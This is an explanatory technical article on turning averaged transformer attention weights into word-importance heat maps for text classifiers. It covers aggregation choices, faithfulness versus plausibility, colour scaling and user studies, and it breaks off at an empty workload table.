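# Averaged attention weights as word-importance scores for text classifiers

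## What are attention weights, and what would it mean to explain a decision?

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a review, or spam or not spam for a message. Many text classifiers are transformers, neural networks that turn every word into a vector (a list of numbers) and then repeatedly update each vector with information from the others. For each pair of positions in the text, an attention weight between 0 and 1 sets how much of one position's vector goes into the update of the other. The weights attach to words and are easy to read out, so people often explain a decision by averaging them into one score per word and colouring the text by score. Whether these scores explain the classifier's decision depends on how the weights enter the calculation and on what counts as an explanation.

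### From a text to class scores

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. It has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the translation from them. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of the same name that keeps only the encoder. Each position in BERT can draw on every other position, to its left and right. The smaller of its two original versions, BERT-base, has 12 layers and represents each position by 768 numbers.

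A classifier of film reviews should label the text "not a dull film" positive. BERT splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and adds a special token, [CLS], at the front and another, [SEP], at the end. If all four words stay whole, that makes six tokens. Each token starts with a vector called its embedding, which is the sum of a learned vector for the token, one for its position and one that marks which text it belongs to when the input is a pair of texts. Attention by itself ignores order, so without the position vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would get the same class.

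The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position $i$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The names come from looking things up: the head compares the query of one position with the keys of all positions, and the closeness of each match sets how much of the matching value vector it takes over. In symbols, for a text of $T$ tokens,

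$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{T}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in BERT-base. The formula divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large values slow down training.

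The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns any list of matching scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. A weight therefore measures how well a key matches relative to the other keys in the same text, and even a poor match gets a positive weight.

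Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between tokens. At each position, the layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection. It then adds the product to the vector that entered the layer, which is called a residual connection, and rescales the sum. Next, the layer applies a feed-forward network (two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them) to each position separately, again with a residual connection. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between positions.

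After the last layer, the classifier multiplies the vector at [CLS] by a matrix with one row per class. This gives one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For two classes, the matrix has 1,536 entries. Training on labelled reviews sets these entries and also adjusts the 110 million parameters in the rest of the model, so that the [CLS] vector comes to hold the information used for the decision.

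### Reading the attention matrix

For a text of $T$ tokens, each head produces a $T \times T$ table of weights. BERT-base has 144 heads, so the six tokens of "not a dull film" give 144 tables of 36 weights each, or 5,184 numbers. A paragraph of 128 tokens gives more than two million.

A row of the table shows where one position gets its information. Row 1 belongs to [CLS], and its fourth entry is the weight given to the value vector at "dull" in the head's output at [CLS]. Row 4 belongs to "dull", and its second entry is the weight given to "not". A column shows where one position's information goes, so column 4 lists how much each of the six positions takes from "dull". *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) describes a token's row as the attention it gives and its column as the attention it receives. Every row sums to 1, but a column has no fixed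 sum and can total close to 6 if all six positions draw heavily on the same token. The table is not symmetric, because queries and keys come from different matrices. For example, "dull" may take much more from "not" than "not" takes from "dull".

People who want to explain a classification usually pick out the [CLS] row. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) does this for a small one-layer classifier. In the last layer of a deeper model, this choice is well justified because the class scores depend only on the final [CLS] vector, so the other five rows of that layer have no effect on the decision. In earlier layers, every row can matter because the vectors at all positions feed later layers. People then merge the heads' [CLS] rows into one score per word, usually by averaging.

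### What an importance score asserts

Someone who colours "dull" darker than "film" is claiming that "dull" had more influence on the classifier's decision. Mylonas and colleagues define their target this way, as one real number per token, measuring its influence on the model's output for one particular input. The claim does not cover the word's influence in other reviews or its meaning in English.

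"Influence" is still ambiguous. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input at a word changed slightly, from saliency, which is the effect of the word as it stands on the prediction. If a linear model multiplies a feature by 5, its sensitivity to that feature is 5 for every text, but the feature contributes nothing to the prediction when its value is 0. Most readers of a heat map probably want to know what each word contributed.

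Whether the assertion is true is easy to confuse with whether it sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. The plausibility of a heat map depends mostly on whether the dark words are the ones a person would have marked.

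An accurate explanation of a classifier's decision can look unreasonable to a person. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to separate newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. Yet their explanation of one decision gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. These words have nothing to do with atheism, but using them fits the training data: "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that highlighted religious vocabulary instead would have looked more sensible but hidden the fault.

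Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, in which an explanation system colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the coloured content words more convincing, so they trust the classifier more when it is right and do better at their task. But the colours don't show how the classifier reached its decisions, so users' success is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

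Agreement with human judgement does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Annotators can mark the words that justify a label, called a rationale. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets with human rationales. They treat overlap with these rationales as a measure of plausibility only, since the model may have relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because anyone who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They worry most about settings such as a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge would take it for the model's actual reasoning.

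An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so any method will go wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Taking words out

If inspection cannot settle whether a score is faithful, intervention may help. In an erasure test, an experimenter removes or masks a word, runs the model again and measures the change. With $f_c(x)$ for the model's output for class $c$, the effect of word $i$ is

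$$f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without word } i),$$

and a text of $n$ words takes $n+1$ runs. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to sentiment classifiers and recorded how the log-probability of the correct label changed. Some words turned out to have negative importance. One recurrent network did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, once "bonehead" was gone.

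Erasure can also test importance scores produced by other methods. If deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest barely changes the output, the model evidently could do without them. DeYoung and colleagues use the term "comprehensiveness" for the drop in the predicted class's probability after this deletion. They also measure "sufficiency", which is how well the selected words support the same prediction on their own.

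The running example shows one weakness of this test. Deleting "not" leaves "a dull film", which is ordinary English with the opposite verdict, so a fall in the positive score is easy to interpret. Deleting "dull" leaves "not a film", a phrase that rarely appears in reviews. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing word or the oddness of the remaining text. Bastings and Filippova point out this ambiguity, which affects every test that feeds a model damaged text. Deleting one word at a time also misses redundancy. In "a superb, brilliant film", either adjective may be enough for a positive verdict, so removing only one changes little and both look unimportant.

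Several attribution methods, which score each token for its part in a chosen output, also work by comparing a text with versions that have something missing. LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of a text with random words left out and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the word scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which scores a word by how much the expected output changes when the word is added to the known part of the input, averaged over all orders in which the words could be added. The exact average is hard to compute, so users approximate it.

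Gradient times input takes less computation. It is the dot product of a token's embedding and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014) applied it to words, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. The paper's integrated gradients method averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as all-zero embeddings, to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline.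 The scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points.

### Why attention is tempting

These methods all need extra computation, either many more runs of the model or a backward pass to obtain gradients. The model already computes attention weights when it makes a decision, so reading them off adds no computation, as Mylonas and colleagues note. The weights are also part of the model's own calculation, since a weight of 0.3 in some head really did multiply a value vector, whereas LIME fits a separate linear model to approximate the original.

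Researchers hoped from the beginning that attention would make models easier to interpret. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned this as a possible side benefit, and Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, called attention "naturally interpretable" on the ground that each weight has a clear meaning. The word "attention" also encourages this view. "The model paid attention to *dull*" sounds like a report of where a person was looking, so readers can easily take it as a reason for the decision.

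Ease of computation is the weakest of these attractions. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, which is still very fast. The clear meaning is a better argument, but it applies to only one step of the computation. Clark and colleagues describe a weight as how much a token counts when a head computes the next vector at one position. An importance score concerns the final class scores, and between the two come the value vectors, the other heads, the output projection, the residual connections, the feed-forward networks and, for all but the last layer, further rounds of attention. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention passes such tests, partly by changing the weights and checking whether the decision changes.

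## How are many heads' weights turned into one score per word?

Before BERT existed, Lin, Feng and colleagues merged attention weights into one score per word in *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017). Their classifier had a single attention step, so the calculation was short. A deep transformer has many more weights, so getting one score per word also requires choosing which layers and which part of each attention matrix to use.

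### The origin in a recurrent network

Lin and colleagues' classifier starts with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text one word at a time, once forwards and once backwards. It produces one vector for each of the $n$ words, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix $H$. A small network with learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ then computes the attention weights $A$ and uses them to summarise the text:

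$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 H^{\top})\big), \qquad M = AH .$$

The softmax normalizes each row of $A$, so the row's $n$ weights sum to 1. Each row of $M$ is the sum of the LSTM vectors weighted by the corresponding row of $A$. Lin and colleagues used 30 rows because a single weighted sum tends to capture only one aspect of a long text. The rest of the classifier receives only $M$.

To show what the classifier drew on, they added up the 30 rows of $A$ and rescaled the result to sum to 1. Each row already sums to 1, so rescaling divides the total by 30, which gives the mean of the rows.

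Lin and colleagues trained the classifier on 500,000 Yelp reviews to predict the number of stars. They coloured the words in five one-star and five five-star reviews by attention weight, picking the reviews at random from test reviews on which the classifier was more than 80% confident. In most of the short reviews, the coloured phrases were the ones that indicated the rating. In one longer five-star review, much of the weight went to "so much fun" and little to "highly recommend" or "amazing food". They judged the maps by eye, so this is evidence that the maps were plausible, not that they were faithful.

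The average also depended on a penalty in the training objective for overlap between the 30 rows. Without the penalty, many rows were nearly the same. When the network had to predict the age of a tweet's author, the average put a lot of weight on "it" without the penalty, and most of the weight on "mail-replies spam" with it. The penalty also raised accuracy on the Yelp reviews from 61.74% to 64.21%. Standard BERT training has no such penalty, so nothing in it directly stops several heads from duplicating one another and counting several times in an average.

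A more important difference between this network and a deep transformer is how many times they apply attention. Lin and colleagues' network applies it once, and the 30 weighted sums are the only path from the text to the class scores, so an LSTM vector with a weight of 0 in every row contributes nothing to them. BERT-base applies attention in 12 successive layers, and residual connections carry earlier results past each of them. A word with almost no weight in the last layer may therefore already have changed the [CLS] vector in the third layer.

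Some researchers still prefer the simpler design for this reason. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) uses one attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM. It reports that preliminary experiments on BERT-like models gave little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible explanations.

### The procedure for a transformer

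For a transformer, the calculation has seven steps:

1. Run the classifier on the text and keep the attention matrix of every head in every layer.
2. Combine the heads of each layer into one matrix.
3. Choose one layer, or combine the layers.
4. Reduce the remaining $T \times T$ matrix to a list of $T$ scores, usually by taking the [CLS] row.
5. Drop the scores of [CLS] and [SEP].
6. Divide the remaining scores by their sum, so that they total 1 again.
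7. Merge the scores of word pieces into one score per word.

The first step needs only a setting in common software. Many people run BERT with a programming library from the company Hugging Face, whose documentation page *Model outputs* describes an option that returns one array per layer. Each array holds a $T \times T$ table of the weights after the softmax for each head and each text.

For the second step, Lopardo and colleagues describe the mean and the maximum as the two most common choices. With $K$ heads, and $\alpha_t^{(k)}$ for the weight that head $k$ gives to token $t$ in the [CLS] row, they are

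$$\text{mean}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_t^{(k)}, \qquad \text{max}_t = \max_{k}\,\alpha_t^{(k)} .$$

Some people sum the weights instead of averaging them. The sum is $K$ times the mean, and $K$ is the same for every token, so the tokens rank in the same order either way. After step 6, the scores are also identical. Mylonas and colleagues left the sum out of their comparison for this reason.

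The mean and the maximum across heads can rank tokens differently. Suppose one of 12 heads gives a token a weight of 0.40 and the other 11 give it almost nothing, while a second token gets 0.10 from every head. The second token has the higher mean (0.10 against about 0.03), but the first has the higher maximum (0.40 against 0.10). Averaging therefore favours tokens that get a little weight from many heads over tokens that get a lot from one, and taking the maximum does the reverse.

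People may also average the weights without deciding to. The attention module in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, averages the weights over the heads by default when it returns them. A user who wants each head's weights separately has to switch this off.

### The calculation for "not a dull film"

Suppose a model with two heads in its last layer classifies "not a dull film" as positive. The table gives each head's [CLS] row and the resulting scores.

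| | [CLS] | not | a | dull | film | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mean, words only, renormalised | – | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.538 | 0.154 | – |

The mean for "dull" is $(0.60 + 0.10)/2 = 0.35$. The six means sum to 1 because each head's weights do, but the six maxima sum to 1.50, so the maxima cannot be read as shares of a whole.

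[CLS] and [SEP] together receive 0.35 of the averaged weight, leaving 0.65 for the four words. Dividing each word's mean by 0.65 gives the last row of the table. "Dull" now has more than half of the total and "not" has less than a quarter, although the decision would make little sense without "not".

Renormalising keeps the words' ranking and the ratios between their scores, but it hides how much weight the special tokens had. If [CLS] and [SEP] together held 0.935 and the four words had 0.015, 0.005, 0.035 and 0.010, the last row would be the same. This is a realistic concern because [SEP] often receives a large share of the weight.

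The order of the steps also affects the scores. An alternative is to drop the special tokens and renormalise within each head before averaging. In head 1 the words hold 0.85 of the weight, so "dull" gets $0.60/0.85 = 0.706$. In head 2 they hold only 0.45, so "dull" gets $0.10/0.45 = 0.222$. The average is 0.464 instead of 0.538, and "not" rises from 0.231 to 0.281. A head that puts most of its weight on special tokens has less effect on the word scores when averaging comes first, but counts as much as any other head when renormalising comes first. Either order is defensible, but readers can't tell which one was used from a caption that says only "averaged attention".

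### Word pieces

All four words in the example are single tokens, but BERT splits rarer words into pieces, each with its own score. If it had split "dull" into two pieces with averaged weights of 0.10 and 0.25, the word would score 0.35 by the sum, 0.25 by the maximum and 0.175 by the mean. "Dull" would then score more than twice as high as "not" (0.15) by the sum, but only slightly higher by the mean.

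Clark and colleagues had to merge the pieces of about 8% of the words in their data when they compared attention weights with grammatical relations. They summed the weights given to a word's pieces and averaged the rows for those pieces, which keeps each row's total at 1. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares language models' attention with the eye movements of people reading the same text, also sums the weights of a word's pieces. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) gives each word the highest score among its pieces.

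The sum is the natural choice if a score is meant to be a share of the total weight, because it counts all the weight given to a word's pieces. It also favours words with many pieces. A rare name in five pieces with 0.04 each scores 0.20, more than a one-piece adjective with 0.15. The mean removes this advantage, but low-weight pieces can pull down the score of a word that has one high-weight piece. With the mean or the maximum, the word scores no longer total 1, so a user who wants shares has to renormalise after merging.

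### The other options

A user can also multiply each word's weights across the heads, or use only one head. In the example, selecting head 1 makes "dull" the top word, with a weight of 0.60 against 0.10 for "not", while selecting head 2 makes "not" the top word, with 0.20 against 0.10 for "dull".

The same three options apply to layers. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies classifiers that detect biased news sentences, calls the [CLS] row of the last layer the most straightforward source of scores. Mihaila's simplest baseline also uses the last layer and averages over its heads. Mylonas and colleagues, however, found that the most common method in the literature averages over the layers as well as the heads and then takes the [CLS] row. Both methods go by names such as "raw attention" or "attention scores",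 although the first uses only 12 of BERT-base's 144 attention matrices and the second uses all of them.

Averaging over layers counts the first layer as much as the last, although only the last feeds directly into the class scores. Some methods instead multiply the layers' attention matrices to try to follow the weights from layer to layer. One of these, attention rollout, first averages each layer's matrix equally with the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection.

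Mylonas and colleagues consider four ways to turn the final matrix into a list of scores: the [CLS] row, the [CLS] column (the weight each token gives to [CLS]), and the mean or the maximum of each token's column.

The column mean weights every position equally, so the attention from "film" to "dull" counts as much as the attention from [CLS] to "dull". *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which describes a defence against hidden triggers planted in language models, averages the matrices of all heads in all layers and then sums each column instead of taking its mean. For a text of $T$ tokens, the column sums total $T$ and the column means total 1, but both rank the tokens in the same order.

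The [CLS] column is harder to justify if the matrix comes from the last layer, where only the [CLS] row affects the decision. Mihaila nevertheless found the column's weights useful for predicting which words people would mark. Instead of averaging the last layer's weights, Mihaila trains a small network on human rationales to combine them into one score per token. For each token, the network takes 24 numbers, one from the [CLS] row and one from the [CLS] column for each of the 12 heads. The network has 417 parameters, and the classifier stays unchanged.

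On a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, using only the column entries matched the human rationales slightly better than using only the row entries, with F1 scores of 0.503 and 0.484. F1 combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the network selected. So weights that played no part in the decision can still produce a convincing explanation of it.

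The options multiply. With $H$ heads per layer and $M$ layers, there are $2 + H$ ways to handle the heads (mean, product or any single head), $2 + M$ ways to handle the layers and four ways to reduce the matrix. For BERT-base this makes

$$(2+12)\times(2+12)\times 4 = 784$$

possible explanations of one decision. Of these, 576 read off a single head in a single layer, and the other 208 combine several matrices. The count does not include the maximum over heads or the different ways of handling special tokens and word pieces.

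Many of the 784 combinations will produce similar maps. But someone who tries a few and keeps the most sensible-looking map is selecting for plausibility, and a reader who sees only that map cannot tell. Mylonas and colleagues note that some studies do not specify how they obtained their attention-based explanations. Their own method computes all the combinations and keeps the one that does best in an erasure test on the given text. This replaces taste with a stated criterion but loses much of the speed that made attention attractive.

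### What follows from the arithmetic

A word's score is usually the mean, across the last layer's heads, of the attention weight from [CLS] to that word. Some properties of averaged attention scores follow from the formula, whatever the classifier has learned.

The scores are never negative, because attention weights are always positive. If "dull" pushed the model towards a negative verdict and "not" pushed it back, the scores could not show that they had opposite effects. LIME and gradient times input can give the two words opposite signs.

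Mylonas and colleagues tried to get negative scores by using the matching scores from before the softmax. After averaging over heads and layers, many explanations contained only negative numbers. The sign of a matching score means little, because adding a constant to a whole row of scores can flip it without changing the attention weights.

The scores also sum to 1, so one token's score can rise only if others fall. If three tokens have matching scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a weight of 0.67. Adding a fourth token with a matching score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, although its own matching score has not changed. In the same way, a second strong adjective in a review can lower the score of the first. Even in a text with no evidence for any class, the scores still sum to 1, and some word usually scores highest.

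Because the total is fixed, scores shrink as texts get longer. The average score before dropping special tokens is $1/T$, which is 0.167 for the six tokens of "not a dull film" and 0.0078 for a paragraph of 128 tokens. A score of 0.05 is less than a third of the average in the short text but more than six times the average in the long one, so comparing raw scores between texts of different lengths is misleading. Multiplying each score by $T$ helps, because a value of 1 then always means an average score.

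In long texts the weight may also be spread so thinly that no word stands out. Clark and colleagues measured the entropy of the [CLS] rows, which rises as a row spreads its weight more evenly. In the last layer of BERT, before any training as a classifier, the entropy averaged 3.89 nats on passages of up to 128 tokens, the same as if the weight were split equally among about 49 tokens. A heat map can still make the top word look striking, depending on how the software scales the colours.

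The scores are the same for every class because the model computes its attention weights before it multiplies the final [CLS] vector by the class matrix. In the example, "dull" scores 0.538 for both the positive and negative classes. Swapping the two rows of the class matrix would reverse every decision but leave every heat map unchanged.

A fixed way of combining the weights is most awkward when a text can have several labels at once. Mylonas and colleagues used a dataset of online comments with eight labels for the type and target of hate speech. With a fixed combination, a comment that the classifier labels both as violent and as directed at a religion gets the same important words for both labels. They instead choose the best available combination separately for each label. The explanations can then differ, but only because they use different heads, layers or parts of the matrix, since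 the weights are the same for all labels.

Making a word's score depend on the predicted class requires information beyond the attention weights. Chen and colleagues also test a variant that multiplies each weight in the last layer by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that weight. A large weight then contributes little if changing it would barely affect the class score, and the products can be negative. This variant needs a backward pass through the model, which adds computation.

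## How are the scores drawn on a text, and what do readers get from them?

A heat map shows each word's score visually, usually as the strength of the word's background colour. The software converts each score into a colour strength between 0 (white) and 1 (full colour). Depending on the conversion, the same scores can look sharply focused or almost even.

### From score to colour

The simplest rule uses the score itself as the colour strength. In "not a dull film", "dull" then gets 0.54 and "a" gets 0.08. In a review of 100 words, however, the average score is 0.01, so almost the whole text stays white. Software therefore often stretches the scores of each text over the available range. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives two formulas for doing this with image heat maps. For a word with score $s_i$ and colour strength $c_i$, they become

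$$c_i = \frac{s_i}{\max_j s_j} \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}.$$

The second formula is known as min-max scaling. The table applies both to the running example and to four scores that are almost equal.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not a dull film": scores | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.538 | 0.154 |
| Divided by the maximum | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.29 |
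| Min-max | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Nearly equal scores | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Divided by the maximum | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Min-max | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Dividing by the maximum preserves ratios, so "dull", with 3.5 times the score of "film", is coloured 3.5 times as strongly. Min-max scaling changes the ratios. It leaves "a" white despite its positive weight, and it colours "not" twice as strongly as "film" although the score of "not" is only 1.5 times as high.

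The nearly equal scores differ by at most 0.02, yet min-max scaling gives one word full colour and another none. A reader would think that the model relied mainly on the third word, when [CLS] attended to all four about equally. Dividing by the maximum avoids this, but it colours all four words strongly, so a reader may conclude that every word mattered a lot. A caption should name the scaling, and a legend with the original scores also helps.

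Like renormalising, both formulas hide how much weight the special tokens had. If the software colours the special tokens too, a large weight on one of them can make the other words look faint. For example, if [SEP] has a weight of 0.70 and "dull" has 0.035, dividing by the maximum gives "dull" a colour strength of 0.05, which is hard to tell from white. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that a single outlier can make a scaled map uninformative unless the software clips the outlier first.

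*DxHF* (2025), which describes a tool for comparing language models' answers, lists bold type, larger letters and font colour, as well as background colour, as ways to mark words. Another option is a bar next to each word. Averaged attention scores need only one hue because they are never negative. Using green for a positive verdict and red for a negative one would wrongly suggest that the words point towards a class.

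### Comparing texts and reading long ones

If the software scales each text separately, readers cannot compare colours between texts. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes this problem for image heat maps. The strongest point of every map gets the same shade, even if its value is far higher in one image than in another. Using one scaling value for the whole set of maps solves this. The paper recommends the 99th percentile of the values, which is less sensitive to a few outliers than the maximum is.

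For attention scores, the software should also correct for text length by multiplying each score by the number of words in the text. "Dull" then scores 2.15, and the four nearly equal words score from 0.96 to 1.04. On a shared scale from 0 to 2.15, "dull" gets full colour and the nearly equal words get 0.45 to 0.48 of full colour, an even medium shade, so readers can see the difference between the two texts.

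A shared scale can leave some texts too pale to read comfortably. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that scaling scores to make them easy to see and scaling them for comparison are different goals. It also explains that the maximum is an unstable value to scale by, because the largest of a set of random draws from a normal distribution grows with the number of draws. If attention scores behave similarly, the top word's score will be further above the average in a 400-word document than in a short sentence, so dividing by that score will make the document's other words paler.

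BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so people often split longer documents into chunks and run the model on each one. The scores then sum to 1 within each chunk, so a chunk with nothing relevant in it gets as much total weight as the chunk with the decisive passage.

Single coloured words are also hard to take in over several pages. Whole sentences can be coloured instead, but adding up the word scores favours long sentences. Twenty words with 0.01 each total 0.20, while a five-word sentence with one word at 0.10 and four at 0.01 totals only 0.14. Averaging ranks the shorter sentence higher (0.028 against 0.010), but it can hide a single important word. A 20-word sentence with one word at 0.10 and the rest at 0.005 averages just under 0.010, so it would look slightly paler than the sentence whose words all score 0.01.

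### Colouring a text or plotting the matrix

Colouring a text requires one score per word, whereas an older kind of display plots the whole attention matrix. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, reproduces an example from machine translation in which English words label the columns, French words label the rows, and the grey level of each cell shows the weight between the two words. A classifier has no output sentence for the second axis. *AttViz* (2020) describes how people instead show the weights as colour saturation over the input text. The AttViz tool also displays the class probabilities, so users can see which other classes the model assigned a high probability.

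In a transformer, the same tokens label both axes of the attention matrix. "Not a dull film" has 36 cells per head, and the heat map uses only the four cells in the [CLS] row that correspond to words. BertViz, an interactive tool that runs in a programming notebook, lets users inspect the rest. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) describes its three views. The head view lists the tokens twice, side by side, and draws lines from each token to the tokens it takes information from. The model view shows all heads in all layers at once, and the neuron view shows how the individual numbers in the query and key vectors produce a weight.

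*Attention Flows* (2020) presents a tool made specifically for classification. It traces connections through all heads and layers down to [CLS], because one layer's combined weights may miss part of what BERT uses. To keep the picture legible, it draws only the connections whose weights exceed a threshold that the user sets. With a threshold of 0.15, the [CLS] rows of the running example keep the connections to "dull" in head 1 and to "not" and [SEP] in head 2. At 0.25, the connection to "not" disappears.

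Matrix displays keep information that coloured text loses, such as which head a weight comes from, so they suit researchers who study individual heads. But 144 matrices are too many to read for someone who wants to know why the classifier labelled a review positive, and none of them shows how much a head affected the class scores.

### How people read shaded words

Even with a well-chosen scale, people do not read the scores accurately. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with words in different shades of red. For each sentence, the crowdworkers rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. The shades came from random numbers, not from attention or any other method, so the experiment measured only how people interpret the colours.

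Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But the ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight characters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Words with strong sentiment got higher ones, which suggests that participants were partly rating how important they themselves thought each word was. If so, they would tend to rate "dull" above "not" even if both had the same shade.

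Participants also judged shades relative to one another, so they tended to rate the same shade lower when other words in the sentence were darker. Some mistook very pale words for uncoloured ones. When a surname was faintly shaded, one participant wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". Min-max scaling makes this mistake more likely because it turns the lowest score in every text pure white.

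Schuff and colleagues replicated the effects of word length and sentence length with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. A third study, with 60 participants and integrated gradients scores, also found an effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced this effect with SHAP values on Wikipedia texts. None of these experiments used attention scores, but the distortions arise from the words and colours rather than from the scoring method, so they probably affect attention maps too.

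In the third study, Schuff and colleagues also tried replacing the colours with bars, giving every word a bar area of the same size with fixed ends for 0 and 1. Word length no longer had an effect, but people still judged words by their rank within the sentence.

### Averaged attention in front of medical experts

Lin and colleagues judged their coloured reviews by eye. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, instead asked medical experts whether averaged attention scores helped them sort research articles by study design, such as systematic reviews or randomised trials. Study design matters in evidence-based medicine because some designs give stronger evidence than others.

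Carvallo and colleagues trained three transformers on 399,737 articles and chose XLNet, which had an average F1 score of 0.97 on 18,854 test articles. BERT scored 0.88, and BioBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text, scored 0.84. The researchers averaged XLNet's last-layer attention weights over the heads. A browser extension displayed the scores on Epistemonikos, a platform for medical evidence that many physicians use.

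Five experts from different specialties each labelled 200 articles. For each article, the extension showed the predicted type, its probability and the abstract. The abstract was either plain text or had the scores drawn in one of three ways: a darker background, darker letters, or a longer bar under the word. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful they found the highlighted words and the predicted probability. In a second phase, they could choose one of these styles or turn the highlighting off, but the paper gives no separate results for this phase.

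The table shows the mean helpfulness of the highlighted words. A dash means that the paper's text gives no figure.

| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

All these means are below 3, the middle of the scale, and bars scored lowest for every type of article. Chart designers tend to recommend bars because people usually judge lengths more precisely than shades. The experts still found bars less helpful, even though bars had removed one of the distortions in Schuff and colleagues' study.

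The experts found the predicted probability, which the model produces anyway, much more helpful than the coloured words. Its mean helpfulness was above 4 for every type of article, and the way the words were encoded made no significant difference to it.

The experts also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Higher numbers mean a heavier workload, except under "performance", where they mean people thought they had done better.

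| Encoding | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
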